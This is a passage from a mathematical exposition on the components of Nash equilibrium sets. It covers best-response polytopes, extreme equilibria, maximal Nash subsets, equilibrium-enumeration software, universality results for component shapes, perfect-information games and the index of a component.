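4. Draw a graph with the vertices as nodes and a line for each extreme equilibrium.
5. Read the maximal Nash subsets off the graph as its largest fully linked groups, and the components as its connected pieces.

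### Labels and best-response polytopes

Every pure strategy of either player is a label. The labels of a mixed strategy are the player's own pure strategies that it gives probability zero and the other player's pure strategies that are best replies to it. In the entry game from the first section, Out has the labels L and R, because Out gives them probability zero, and ℓ and r, because both are best replies to Out.

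A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when the two strategies together have all the labels. If a label is missing, a player plays the corresponding pure strategy with positive probability although it is not a best reply, which cannot happen in equilibrium. For example, the pair (Out, ℓ) lacks the label Out because player 1 would earn more from L.

The polytopes express the labels as linear inequalities. Let aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ be the payoffs to players 1 and 2 when player 1 chooses row i and player 2 chooses column j. The best-response polytopes are

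P = all x with xᵢ ≥ 0 for every row i and Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ 1 for every column j,

Q = all y with yⱼ ≥ 0 for every column j and Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ 1 for every row i.

Each inequality is labelled by its row or column, and a point has that label if the inequality holds with equality there. The coordinates of a point need not sum to 1. To turn a mixed strategy of player 1 into a point of P, we divide it by the best payoff player 2 can get against it. The inequalities for player 2's best replies then hold with equality, and those for player 2's other pure strategies do not. Dividing the point by the sum of its coordinates recovers the mixed strategy.

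This requires the best payoff to be positive against every strategy, since otherwise the region is unbounded. If the best payoff is not always positive, we can add the same constant to all of a player's payoffs without changing any best reply.

In the entry game, P has the inequalities 2x(Out) + x(L) ≤ 1 for ℓ and 2x(Out) + 3x(R) ≤ 1 for r. Q has 2y(ℓ) + 2y(r) ≤ 1 for Out, 3y(ℓ) ≤ 1 for L and y(r) ≤ 1 for R. The last one never holds with equality, because the inequality for Out already keeps y(r) at or below 1/2. These are the vertices of P, apart from the origin:

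| (x(Out), x(L), x(R)) | Strategy of player 1 | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 0, 0) | Out | L, R, ℓ, r |
| (0, 1, 0) | L | Out, R, ℓ |
| (0, 0, 1/3) | R | Out, L, r |
| (0, 1, 1/3) | L with probability 3/4, R with 1/4 | Out, ℓ, r |

And these are the vertices of Q:

| (y(ℓ), y(r)) | Strategy of player 2 | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 0) | ℓ | L, r |
| (1/3, 1/6) | ℓ with probability 2/3, r with 1/3 | Out, L |
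| (0, 1/2) | r | Out, ℓ |

We can ignore the origins of P and Q. The origin of P has only player 1's pure strategies as labels, so it must be paired with a vertex of Q that has all of player 2's. The only such vertex is the origin of Q. Together the two origins have every label, but they do not correspond to any strategies.

### Extreme equilibria

No vertex of Q has the label R, so player 1's vertex must have it, which leaves L and Out. The vertex L lacks the labels L and r, and only ℓ has both. The vertex Out lacks only the label Out, which the other two vertices of Q have. The game therefore has three extreme equilibria: (L, ℓ), Out with the mixture (2/3, 1/3), and (Out, r).

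These three points determine all the other equilibria. Any equilibrium (x, y) of a two-player game can be rescaled so that x is a point of P and y is a point of Q. The points of P that have all the labels of x form a face of P, such as a vertex, an edge or a side, and the same holds for y in Q. Every vertex of the first face has at least the labels of x, and every vertex of the second has at least the labels of y, so any vertex of one forms a completely labelled pair with any vertex of the other. Since x and y are mixtures of the vertices of their faces, every equilibrium is a mixture of extreme equilibria.

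Not every mixture of equilibria is an equilibrium, so the converse requires a condition on every pair of vertices. Suppose U is a set of vertices of P and V a set of vertices of Q, and every pair (u, v) with u in U and v in V is completely labelled. Then any mixture of the vertices in U, paired with any mixture of the vertices in V, is an equilibrium. To see this, note that an inequality holds with equality at a mixture exactly when it does so at every point with positive weight. If a label were missing from both mixtures, it would therefore be missing from some u in U and some v in V, and the pair (u, v) would not be completely labelled.

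Rescaling back to probabilities changes the weights in a mixture but keeps straight lines straight, so both arguments carry over to the strategies themselves.

### From pairs of vertices to components

The graph for the entry game has three lines. One joins L to ℓ, and the other two join Out to r and to the mixture (2/3, 1/3). The two remaining vertices of P have no lines, so we drop them.

A Nash subset is a set of strategies for player 1 combined with a set of strategies for player 2 such that every pair is an equilibrium. It is maximal if no larger Nash subset contains it. Each maximal Nash subset corresponds to a maximal clique in the graph. A clique here is a group of nodes from both sides in which every node of one player is linked to every node of the other, and it is maximal if no other node can be added. The subset contains every pair made of a mixture of player 1's nodes and a mixture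 of player 2's nodes. The entry game has two maximal cliques. L with ℓ gives the isolated equilibrium, and Out with the other two nodes gives the segment.

Maximal Nash subsets can overlap, so a component may contain several of them. Two facts show that the components are exactly the connected pieces of the graph:

- Lines that share a node belong to the same component. If u is in equilibrium with both v and v′, it is also in equilibrium with every mixture of them, and these mixtures form a segment between the two extreme equilibria. A route through the graph therefore gives a path of equilibria.
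- Subsets from different pieces of the graph cannot touch. The strategies of each player in a maximal Nash subset form a face of that player's polytope. If two subsets had an equilibrium in common, their faces would overlap for both players. The overlap of two faces is again a face, so the subsets would share a vertex for each player, and the two pieces of the graph would be connected.

Each piece of the graph therefore gives one connected set, and these finitely many closed sets are disjoint. The entry game has two such sets.

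John Nash considered maximal Nash subsets in 1951, calling them sub-solutions. In 1958 Vorob'ev proposed a method for finding all equilibria from vertices, which Kuhn simplified in 1961. Mangasarian showed in 1964 that every equilibrium is a mixture of extreme equilibria. Millham studied maximal Nash subsets in 1974, and Winkels (1979) and Jansen used them to characterise the equilibrium set. In *Maximal nash subsets for bimatrix games* (1981), Jansen showed that the equilibrium set is the union of finitely many maximal Nash subsets and derived their dimensions.

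If all payoffs are positive, the dimension of the subset can be calculated from any equilibrium in its interior. The dimension of player 2's side is the number of columns that player 2 uses minus the rank of the matrix of player 1's payoffs in those columns and in the rows that are best replies. Player 1's side works the same way, with the roles swapped. In the entry game's segment, player 2 uses two columns and player 1's only best reply is Out, so the matrix is (2, 2), which has rank 1, and player 2's side has dimension 2 − 1 = 1. Player 1's side has dimension 1 − 1 = 0.

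### A game whose equilibria form a loop

Kohlberg and Mertens constructed a game in which six maximal Nash subsets join into a single component:

| | ℓ | r | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| b | 1, −1 | −2, −2 | 0, −1 |
| m | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Some payoffs are negative, so we add 3 to all of them. The inequalities of Q are then

t: 4y(ℓ) + 3y(c) + 2y(r) ≤ 1

m: 2y(ℓ) + 3y(c) + 2y(r) ≤ 1

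b: 4y(ℓ) + 3y(c) + y(r) ≤ 1

The left-hand sides for m and b never exceed the one for t. In terms of the game, t is always a best reply, m is one only if player 2 never plays ℓ, and b is one only if player 2 never plays r. Apart from the origin, the vertices of Q are therefore just player 2's three pure strategies. The game is symmetric, with ℓ, c and r corresponding to t, m and b, so ℓ is always a best reply for player 2, c is one only if player 1 never plays t, and r is one only if player 1 never plays b. The labels are:

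| Player 1's vertex | Labels | Player 2's vertex | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | m, b, ℓ, r | ℓ | t, b, c, r |
| m | t, b, ℓ, c, r | c | t, m, b, ℓ, r |
| b | t, m, ℓ, c | r | t, m, ℓ, c |

Of the nine pairs, (t, c) lacks the label c, (m, ℓ) lacks m, and (b, r) lacks both b and r. The other six are extreme equilibria. The graph links t to ℓ and r, m to c and r, and b to ℓ and c. These links form a cycle from t through r, m, c, b and ℓ back to t.

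Every node has lines to exactly two partners, and no two nodes of one player have the same two partners. Each maximal clique therefore consists of one node and its two partners, and it gives a segment of equilibria in which one player plays a fixed pure strategy and the other mixes two. In one segment, for example, player 1 plays t and player 2 mixes ℓ and r. In the next, player 2 plays r and player 1 mixes t and m. Each of the six segments shares an endpoint with the next, and together they form a loop. The game thus has six extreme equilibria (the corners of the loop), six maximal Nash subsets (the segments) and one component (the whole loop).

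Payoffs vary along the loop, and at its six corners they are, in order, (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). The one-outcome result for generic trees does not apply here, because some ties in the strategic form do not come from unreached moves. The game is best known for how the loop responds to small changes in payoffs.

In *Game Theory Explorer*, Savani and von Stengel (2014) ran an equivalent version of the game through their software and also found that the loop was the only component. They also give a game with a similar loop and a second component. Each player chooses one of three options, and both lose 1 if their choices match and get 0 otherwise. The six pure combinations in which the choices differ are the corners of the loop. The second component is the isolated equilibrium in which both players choose each option with probability 1/3.

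### Algorithms and their limits

Most of the computation goes into listing the vertices, whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the game. The number of possible supports grows even faster, where a support is the set of pure strategies that a player uses with positive probability. For games with n strategies per player, von Stengel puts the maximum at about 4ⁿ pairs of supports but only about 2.6ⁿ vertices. With 15 strategies per player, that is roughly a billion pairs of supports and fewer than two million vertices.

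Avis, Rosenberg, Savani and von Stengel compared two algorithms in 2010. The first, lrsnash, builds on Avis's program lrs, which lists the vertices of a polytope. The simplex algorithm of linear programming moves along edges from any vertex to a best one. A fixed rule for choosing the next edge gives each vertex a unique path, and these paths form a tree. To reach every vertex, lrs follows the tree backwards from the best vertex. The lrsnash algorithm needs to do this for only one of the two polytopes. For each vertex it finds, it identifies the missing labels and lists the vertices of the face of the other polytope that has those labels. In the entry game, the vertex for Out lacks only the label Out. The face of Q with that label is an edge, and its two ends give the two extreme equilibria with Out.

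The second algorithm, EEE ("enumeration of extreme equilibria"), comes from 2001 work by Audet and colleagues. It chooses one inequality at a time to hold with equality, for either player, and backtracks through the possible choices, without first listing the vertices of a polytope. The implementation in the 2010 paper uses exact integer arithmetic. Savani and von Stengel report that it performs better than lrsnash for games of size 15 × 15 and larger.

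Both algorithms take exponential time, so a faster program can handle only slightly larger games. According to Savani and von Stengel, a tenfold difference in speed matters mainly between about 15 and 20 strategies per player. Above 25, and certainly above 30, a full enumeration takes too long to be practical. Savani's older online solver, *Solve a Bimatrix Game*, accepts games up to 15 × 15.

For larger games, one can still look for single equilibria with the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which follows a path of almost completely labelled vertex pairs until it reaches an equilibrium. Different starting labels may lead to different equilibria, but trying them all may not find every equilibrium. Von Stengel describes a 3 × 3 game by Robert Wilson with three equilibria in which every standard starting point leads to the same one. The search can therefore show that a component exists, but not that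 there are no others.

Even modest game trees can exceed these limits because they have so many pure strategies. The sequence form reduces the problem by assigning probabilities to a player's sequences of moves rather than to complete plans. In an example by Savani and von Stengel, player 2 has twelve strategies even after merging plans that differ only at points the player's own moves rule out. A mixed strategy therefore has eleven free probabilities, while the sequence form has four. Game Theory Explorer uses this method to list all equilibria of smaller trees.

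Vertex enumeration may also extend beyond ordinary strategic forms. *Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games* (2025) reformulates games with low-rank payoff matrices as games in which each player chooses from a general polytope, and shows that vertex enumeration still works on the reformulated games. It suggests that tools such as lrsnash could probably be generalised in the same way.

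### What the software reports

Game Theory Explorer lists the components directly. It numbers each player's distinct strategies that occur in extreme equilibria and describes each component by combinations of these numbers. For instance, "{1} x {1, 2}" means that player 1's first listed strategy forms an equilibrium with any mixture of player 2's first two.

Savani and von Stengel demonstrate this with a game in which player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 observes the choice before responding. The program finds four extreme equilibria and two components. In one component, player 1 plays T and the players get the backward-induction payoffs (5, 2). In the other, player 1 plays B because player 2 would respond to T with the worse of her two moves at least half the time, and the payoffs are (4, 4). Each component is a segment along which only player 2's response to the unchosen move changes.

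Other programs leave more to the user. One is lrsnash, which is part of *lrslib linux binaries v7.3* (2024). The sample output in Avis and Lensberg's *Man page of lrsnash* lists three equilibria in exact fractions, with the payoffs and a total count, but does not group them into components. Gambit, a collection of game theory software, includes the command gambit-enummixed, which also finds extreme points. The Gambit Project's *Command-line tools* describes the equilibrium set as a union of convex sets. To get components from this description, the user has to join the convex sets that share points.

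### Common mistakes

Support enumeration is the most familiar way of finding equilibria by hand. One guesses which pure strategies each player uses, solves for the probabilities that make the players indifferent among them, and checks that no other strategy gives a higher payoff. Textbook versions often consider only supports of equal size, which is enough if the game is nondegenerate, meaning that no mixed strategy has more pure best replies than it has pure strategies in its support. The entry game is degenerate because the pure strategy Out has two pure best replies.

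In the entry game, the method finds (L, ℓ) and (Out, r) from supports of size one. With the supports {Out, L} and {ℓ, r}, player 1 is indifferent only if y(ℓ) = 2/3, and player 2 is indifferent only if x(L) = 0. If the program accepts a probability of zero, it also returns Out with the mixture (2/3, 1/3). That makes three equilibria, an odd number as expected for a nondegenerate game, and the output does not show that the two with Out are the ends of a segment. Finding the segment requires pairing the support {Out} with {ℓ, r}, which gives an equation that every y satisfies.

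The loop game gives clearer warning signs. It has six pure equilibria, and a nondegenerate game cannot have an even number of equilibria in total. Some pairs of equal-sized supports also give equations with infinitely many solutions. With {t, b} and {ℓ, c}, for example, player 1 is indifferent whatever player 2 does, so a program written for unique solutions will fail or skip the case.

A different mistake is to treat the number of extreme equilibria, or the number of maximal Nash subsets, as the number of components. Belhaiza, Audet and Hansen (2014), in *A note on bimatrix game maximal Selten subsets*, analyse a game by Borm and colleagues in which the three numbers all differ:

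| | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | −3, 3 | −3, 0 | −3, 0 | −3, 2 |
| r₂ | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | −6, 0 |
| r₃ | −3, 0 | −3, 0 | −3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Their program finds ten extreme equilibria. It then uses a slightly different graph, whose nodes are the extreme equilibria themselves. A line joins two of them if each player can use their strategy from either one and the result is always an equilibrium. The maximal cliques of this graph give the six maximal Nash subsets.

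In the largest subset, player 1 always plays r₂, and player 2 plays c₄ with probability at most 2/3. This subset is a three-dimensional solid with six corners. The other five subsets are line segments that form a chain from one corner of the solid to another, so all ten extreme equilibria belong to one component. Belhaiza and colleagues report dimensions of 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 for the six subsets, which are all too high. The largest subset can have at most three dimensions, because player 1's strategy is fixed and player 2 has only four pure strategies. Each of the other subsets has two extreme points and therefore one dimension.

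Rounding can change the number of components as well. Suppose player 2 receives 0.3 instead of 2 after Out in the entry game, which does not change the equilibria. If a program enters 0.3 in one column and computes 0.1 + 0.2 for the other, standard floating-point arithmetic makes the second number larger by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. This breaks the tie that produces the segment, as the small payoff perturbations in the first section did, so the program finds either three isolated equilibria or only (L, ℓ). If the program instead treats very small differences as zero, it may create ties in games that have none.

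The programs by Avis and colleagues use exact arithmetic because a vertex's labels depend on whether certain quantities are exactly zero. Fractions would need constant simplification, which integer pivoting avoids by storing the whole system of equations as integers with one common determinant. Users still have to enter the payoffs exactly, because exact arithmetic treats 1/3 in one cell and 0.333 in another as different payoffs.

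## Games with three or more players, and the shapes a component can take

The two-player procedure breaks down with three players, because expected payoffs are no longer linear in the other players' probabilities. If player 2 plays column j with probability yⱼ and player 3 plays strategy k with probability zₖ, player 1's expected payoff from row i is

Σⱼₖ aᵢⱼₖ yⱼ zₖ,

which multiplies unknowns by each other. With N players, the indifference conditions can have degree N − 1. The boundaries between best-reply regions can then bend, so there are no polytopes whose vertices describe the whole equilibrium set.

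### Irrational probabilities and curved pieces

In a two-player game with rational payoffs, the extreme equilibria solve linear equations, so their probabilities are rational. With three players, equilibrium probabilities can be irrational even if the payoffs are rational. Suppose each player chooses 0 or 1, and x, y and z are their probabilities of choosing 1. We can pick payoffs that make player 1 indifferent only if y = z, player 3 only if x = y, and player 2 only if xz = 1/2. (For the last condition, player 2 always gets 1/2 for choosing 0, and for choosing 1 gets 1 if both others also choose 1 and nothing otherwise.) The game's only completely mixed equilibrium, meaning one in which every player gives every pure strategy positive probability, has x = y = z = 1/√2, about 0.707.

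The example uses Datta's method, which works for any polynomial in one unknown. The method builds a three-player game in which the polynomial's roots between 0 and 1 are the probabilities with which player 1 uses a given strategy in the completely mixed equilibria. In 1951, Nash gave a three-player game with whole-number payoffs in which every equilibrium has at least one irrational probability.

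Components can also be curved. Turocy (2007), in *Towards a Black-Box Solver for Finite Games*, discusses a game by Nau, Gomez Canovas and Hansen in which player 1 chooses T or B, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses W or E:

| | L, W | R, W | L, E | R, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3 |

Let t, l and w be the probabilities of T, L and W. Player 1 earns l(1 − w) from T and 3lw from B. Player 2 earns t(1 − w) from L and 3tw from R. If w = 1/4, both are indifferent whatever the other does. Player 3 earns 2tl from W and 3(1 − t)(1 − l) from E, and is indifferent if

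2tl = 3(1 − t)(1 − l), so l = 3(1 − t)/(3 − t).

These equilibria form a curve from (B, L) to (T, R). At t = 1/2, l is 3/5, whereas on a straight line it would be 1/2.

A straight segment begins at each end of the curve. If players 1 and 2 play (T, R), player 3 gets nothing from either strategy, and player 2 has no reason to switch from R if w is at least 1/4. The same range of w applies to (B, L). (Turocy prints these ranges with player 3's two strategies interchanged.) Turocy compares the component to an American football goal with a curved crossbar. The only equilibrium outside the component is the isolated point (B, R, E).

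### One system of equations for each choice of supports

Support enumeration can still find all equilibria of such a game, provided that it covers supports of every size. Each choice of supports now gives a system of polynomial equations, and one has to discard complex solutions and any that fail the usual checks. The football goal comes from five choices of supports: two pure combinations, two in which only player 3 mixes, and one in which all players mix.

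A single system may have several separate solution pieces. The last step is to join pieces from different systems if one contains limit points of the other. In the example, the ends of the curve lie on the two posts, so all five pieces form one component.

The two main ways to solve the systems are computer algebra and homotopy continuation. Computer algebra transforms a system exactly, for example into a Gröbner basis, an equivalent system that is easier to solve. Homotopy continuation starts with a simpler system whose solutions are known, gradually changes its coefficients into those of the original system, and follows each solution numerically. Turocy chose continuation partly because it had outperformed Gröbner bases in tests by Datta.

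Portakal, in *Polynomial systems arising from Nash equilibria*, applies continuation to a game with three players and three strategies each. The completely mixed equilibria satisfy six equations in six unknowns, two for each player. A general theorem bounds the number of isolated solutions with no zero coordinate, and for games the bound reduces to a counting problem that McKelvey and McLennan solved in 1997. Here the bound is the number of ways to distribute the six unknowns among the three players, two to each, so that nobody receives their own. There are ten ways, and the program finds ten solutions. Two of them are real, and only one has all probabilities positive: (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) for player 1, (3/8, 3/8, 1/4) for player 2 and (5/9, 1/9, 1/3) for player 3.

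For three players with two strategies each, the same count gives two. A three-player game can have exactly two equilibria with the same supports, which is impossible in a two-player game because there the equilibria with given supports form a convex set. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025), which describes an extension to an algebra program, contains a family of such three-player games that depends on a number e. If e is between −3/2 and 0, the game has two completely mixed equilibria. At e = 0 they merge into one, a double solution of the equations, and for any other e there are none.

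### What the software can and cannot do

Three players with five strategies each have 31³ = 29,791 combinations of supports. Turocy's program removes those that contain a dominated strategy, which left an average of 12,617 in games with random payoffs. Solving them took almost two hours per game on a 2007 desktop computer and produced about 94,000 solutions that were not equilibria and 28 that were.

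Games from applications are often more manageable. In one study of cost sharing, four players each chose among 21 levels of demand, so each player had about two million supports. Given the payoffs, a player could mix only two neighbouring levels, which left 20 mixed supports per player.

The program gambit-enumpoly, in the current Gambit software, also goes through the supports. According to Gambit's *Equilibrium computation*, it repeatedly divides the space of strategies into smaller cells until each contains at most one equilibrium. This works only if the equilibria are isolated. If the equations are degenerate, the program can label the support "singular", but according to Gambit's manual a singular support need not contain a continuum. A double solution like the one at e = 0 might also lead to this label.

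In the manual's example, a three-player tree known as Selten's horse, the program lists four equilibria. In two of them, players 1 and 2 play the same pure strategies, and player 3 uses the first of two strategies with probability 0 in one and 1/4 in the other. Every probability in between also gives an equilibrium, so these two are the ends of a segment. The other two differ only in player 2's probabilities and are the ends of a second segment. The game therefore has infinitely many equilibria in two components, but the program lists only the ends of each, and the user has to work out the rest.

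Gambit's *Sample games* has the same omission. It lists three pure equilibria, two partly mixed ones and a continuum of completely mixed ones for the football-goal game. The game has infinitely many partly mixed equilibria, because every point on the two posts is partly mixed except the pure equilibria at their ends.

Recent algebraic packages have a narrower purpose. *Nash Loci* (2026) considers only completely mixed equilibria, solving the equations over the complex numbers and then checking which solutions are positive. Finding the other equilibria would require repeating the calculation for every smaller support. Datta points to work by Sommese and Verschelde that extends continuation to curves and surfaces of solutions, which would help find the pieces of a component but not join them. Game Theory Explorer lists the components of two-player games, but none of these programs does so for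 three or more players.

### Three players who want to disagree

In small games with enough symmetry, one can find the components by hand. Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1. Each player gets 0 if all three choices agree and 1 otherwise.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of choosing 1. Player 1 gets 1 − p₂p₃ from choosing 1 and 1 − (1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) from choosing 0. The difference is

(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) − p₂p₃ = 1 − p₂ − p₃.

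The products cancel, so player 1 prefers to play 1 if p₂ + p₃ is below 1, prefers to play 0 if it is above 1, and is indifferent if it equals 1. The same holds for the other players.

If all three mix, then p₂ + p₃ = p₁ + p₃ = p₁ + p₂ = 1, and every probability is 1/2.

Otherwise someone plays a pure strategy. If player 1 chooses 1 for certain, player 2 compares 1 + p₃ with 1, and chooses 0 unless p₃ = 0. So either player 2 or player 3 chooses 0 for certain. The other player's sum is then 1 + 0 = 1, and that player is indifferent among all probabilities. Player 1 remains willing to choose 1, because p₂ + p₃ is at most 1. The case in which player 1 chooses 0 is the mirror image.

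In every equilibrium other than the completely mixed one, then, one player surely chooses 0, another surely chooses 1, and the third is free. There are six ways to assign these roles, and each gives an edge of the cube of all (p₁, p₂, p₃). The edges link the six pure combinations in which the players disagree:

100 – 110 – 010 – 011 – 001 – 101 – 100.

One component is a closed loop around the cube that passes through every corner except 000 and 111. Every player gets 1 on this loop, and its index is 0. The other component is the centre of the cube, where every player gets 3/4 and the index is +1.

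*Where Strategic and Evolutionary Stability Depart* generalises this to any number of players and strategies, where every player gets 1 unless all make the same choice. One component is again the point where all players mix equally, and the other contains all profiles where the payoff is 1, except that with two players and two strategies each, those profiles are two separate points. With two players and three strategies each, the game is, up to a constant, the mismatching game from the previous section, which also has a loop and an isolated point.

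### Building a component from polynomial equations

Components can be much more complicated than a loop. Datta proved that every real algebraic variety, meaning the set of real solutions to some polynomial equations, is isomorphic to the set of completely mixed equilibria of some three-player game, and also to that of some game with more players but only two strategies each. "Isomorphic" is slightly loose here, because the set of equilibria may be a thickened copy of the variety with extra dimensions.

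The construction has to deal with two restrictions on indifference equations. A player's equation never contains that player's own probabilities, and no probability in it appears squared. We can otherwise get any coefficients we want by setting every payoff from the player's first strategy to 0 and choosing suitable payoffs for any other strategy.

To get a square, we add a player whose probability must equal someone else's. A circle needs five players, X, X′, Y, Y′ and W, with probabilities x, x′, y, y′ and w of choosing the second of two strategies. We choose payoffs so that

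- Y is indifferent if x′ = x;
- X is indifferent if y′ = y;
- W is indifferent if xx′ + yy′ − x − y + 7/16 = 0;
- X′ is indifferent if w = 1/2;
- Y′ is always indifferent.

For the first condition, for instance, Y's second strategy wins 1 if only X′ uses the second strategy and loses 1 if only X does. Substituting x′ = x and y′ = y into W's condition gives (x − 1/2)² + (y − 1/2)² = 1/16, a circle of radius 1/4. All its points are completely mixed, and it stays away from the boundary, where some player's strategy is pure. No other equilibria can therefore be close to the circle, so it is a component.

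Datta's three-player version does the same calculation with fewer players. It uses Horner's rule, which evaluates a polynomial by alternately multiplying and adding, so that αx² + βx + γ becomes (αx + β)x + γ. Player 2's probabilities store the intermediate results, rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, and player 3's indifference conditions link each result to the next. For the circle, the general formula gives the players 3, 8 and 9 pure strategies.

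Nash and Tognoli proved that every compact smooth manifold has the shape of some real algebraic variety. Spheres, doughnuts and their higher-dimensional analogues can therefore all occur, if necessary in thickened form. But Datta's theorem covers only completely mixed equilibria. If these approach the boundary, their component may also include equilibria with smaller supports, and the theorem does not determine its shape.

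### Building a component from payoffs of 0 and 1

*Universality of Nash Components* (Balkenborg and Vermeulen, 2012) avoids this problem with a different construction. Each player has two strategies, A and B, and every combination of pure strategies gives all players the same payoff, either 0 or 1. The "success set" contains all mixed profiles with an expected payoff of 1.

A profile has payoff 1 only if every pure combination it can produce has payoff 1. These combinations are the corners of a face of the cube of mixed strategies, so the success set is a union of faces. It also contains every face whose corners all have payoff 1. For example, if it contains the four edges of a square face, it also contains the inside of the square.

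Everyone gets the highest possible payoff in the success set, so all its profiles are equilibria. Balkenborg and Vermeulen also prove that there are no other equilibria nearby. In a profile close to one of the faces but with a payoff below 1, some players play the pure strategy that the face requires with probability slightly below 1. The total of what each of them would gain by playing it with certainty is positive, so at least one of them has a reason to deviate. The success set is therefore made up of whole components.

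To produce a given shape, we divide it into points, segments, triangles and so on, and assign a player to each corner. The common payoff is 1 if the players who choose A are exactly the corners of one of these pieces, and 0 otherwise. For example, the outline of a triangle has three corners and three sides, so the payoff is 1 if one or two of the three players choose A. This is the disagreement game, and its loop is a copy of the outline. Dividing the surface of a doughnut this way takes at least seven corners, so this method needs at least seven players to produce it.

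The result extends from polyhedral shapes to every connected, closed and bounded semialgebraic set, because all such sets have triangulations. Every component is a set of this kind, as the first section showed, so no other restriction on shape applies to all components.

The construction usually creates other equilibria too, such as the centre of the cube in the disagreement game. Balkenborg and Vermeulen (2019) removed this limitation in *On the topology of the set of Nash equilibria* by proving that any nonempty, closed and bounded semialgebraic set, connected or not, has the same shape as the entire equilibrium set of some game. The two-player loop game is a simple example, since its entire equilibrium set is a loop.

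These theorems preserve a set's shape but may stretch or bend it. *Semi-algebraic sets and equilibria of binary games* (2016) reproduces the set exactly, but only in the strategies of some of the players. For any nonempty, closed and bounded semialgebraic set of points with n coordinates between 0 and 1, there is a game with two strategies per player in which the first n players' equilibrium probabilities form that set. This gives less information about components, because separate components can overlap when one ignores the other players' probabilities.

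The 2012 and 2016 constructions may both need many players. Balkenborg and Vermeulen thought in 2012 that three players might be enough for every shape of component, because Bubelis had shown how to reduce games with more players to three-player games. They left open both this question and the same question for two players.

### Games with simpler components

In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium set is convex, so it has only one component. Let v be the value of the game, the highest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee. A strategy of player 1 is optimal if its expected payoff is at least v against every pure strategy of player 2. These conditions are linear, so player 1's optimal strategies form a polytope, and so do player 2's. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when both are optimal, so the equilibrium set is the product of two polytopes, which is convex.

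This does not extend to three players. We can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who has only one strategy and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The equilibria stay the same, including any loops they form.

Trees with perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, are another restrictive case. Demichelis, Ritzberger and Swinkels (2002), in *The Simple Geometry of Perfect Information Games*, prove that if the payoffs are generic, every component is contractible, meaning that it can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself and so has no holes. With two players, every component is also convex when strategies are described by the probabilities of moves at each point in the tree.

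As in any generic tree, the equilibria in a component differ only at points that play does not reach. With two players, one player's gain from deviating is linear in the other's choices at those points, so a deviation that is not worthwhile at either of two equilibria is not worthwhile at any average of them.

With three players, the gain can depend on a product of probabilities. In an example by Demichelis and colleagues, player 1 can stop, for payoffs of (5, 0, 0), or pass to player 2. Player 2 can stop, for (0, 3, 3), or pass to player 3, who chooses between (9, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1). Player 1 stops in every equilibrium. If player 2 would stop with probability q and player 3 would choose (9, 1, 2) with probability r, this requires

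(1 − q)(1 + 8r) ≤ 5.

The points (q, r) = (0, 1/2) and (4/9, 1) both satisfy the condition with equality. Their midpoint is not an equilibrium, because passing there would give player 1 about 5.44, so the component is not convex.

The component is still contractible. Lowering r to 0 and then raising q to 1 brings every profile to the same point, and each profile remains an equilibrium throughout because both steps make passing less attractive to player 1. The general proof works backwards through the tree in the same way, changing each unreached choice to the one that is worst for the player whose deviation would lead there. The end point is a pure equilibrium, so every component contains one. The end point need not be the backward-induction equilibrium, which has q = r = 1 here. Moving straight towards that equilibrium can fail, because raising r to 1 while q is still 0 would give player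 1 a payoff of 9 from passing.

Generic payoffs are essential. Demichelis and colleagues change the payoffs in this tree to (0, 0, 0) if either player 1 or player 2 stops, and to (2, −1, 0) and (−1, 2, 0) for player 3's two choices, so player 3 is always indifferent. If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, there are equilibria in which players 1 and 2 both pass, and others in which both stop because neither can gain by passing alone. These two sets of equilibria connect at both ends of this range. At r = 1/3, player 1 becomes indifferent and can switch to stopping, after which player 2 can switch too. At r = 2/3, they can switch in the opposite order. The game's only component therefore has a hole, like a circle. Its subgame-perfect equilibria still form a contractible set, as Demichelis and colleagues prove for every game with perfect information, whatever the payoffs.

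## Giving each component an index

The index of a component is the sum obtained by making a small generic change in payoffs and counting each equilibrium near the component as +1 or −1. The sum is the same for every sufficiently small generic change, so a component with a nonzero index always has equilibria near it after such a change. The indices of all the components of a game sum to +1. Both this total and the invariance of the index follow from a theorem that Kohlberg and Mertens proved about the set of all games of a given size.

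### The structure theorem

For games of a given size, the graph of equilibria is the set of all pairs of a game and one of its equilibria. The first section used half of the structure theorem, which is that this graph is homeomorphic to the space of payoffs. The proof is a change of variables, which Pahl sets out in his 2023 paper.

Start by splitting each player's payoffs into two parts. Let gᵢ(s) be the average payoff to player i from the pure strategy s, taken over all combinations of the other players' pure strategies. Let G̃ᵢ be what remains of the payoffs after subtracting these averages. Given an equilibrium σ, keep G̃ᵢ and replace gᵢ(s) with

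zᵢ(s) = σᵢ(s) + player i's expected payoff from s against the others' strategies in σ.

The new list has as many numbers as the old one, yet it determines both the game and the equilibrium. Suppose player i earns v in the equilibrium. A strategy that player i uses pays exactly v, so its z is σᵢ(s) + v. A strategy that player i does not use has probability zero and pays at most v, so its z is at most v. In both cases

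σᵢ(s) = max(zᵢ(s) − v, 0).

The sum of the right-hand sides over all s falls as v rises, and it equals 1 for exactly one v. The numbers zᵢ therefore determine v and σᵢ, which is the mixed strategy closest to zᵢ. Once we know every player's strategy, we can subtract σᵢ(s) and the G̃ᵢ part of the payoff from zᵢ(s) to get gᵢ(s). Any choice of G̃ and z gives a game and an equilibrium in this way, and every step is continuous in both directions.

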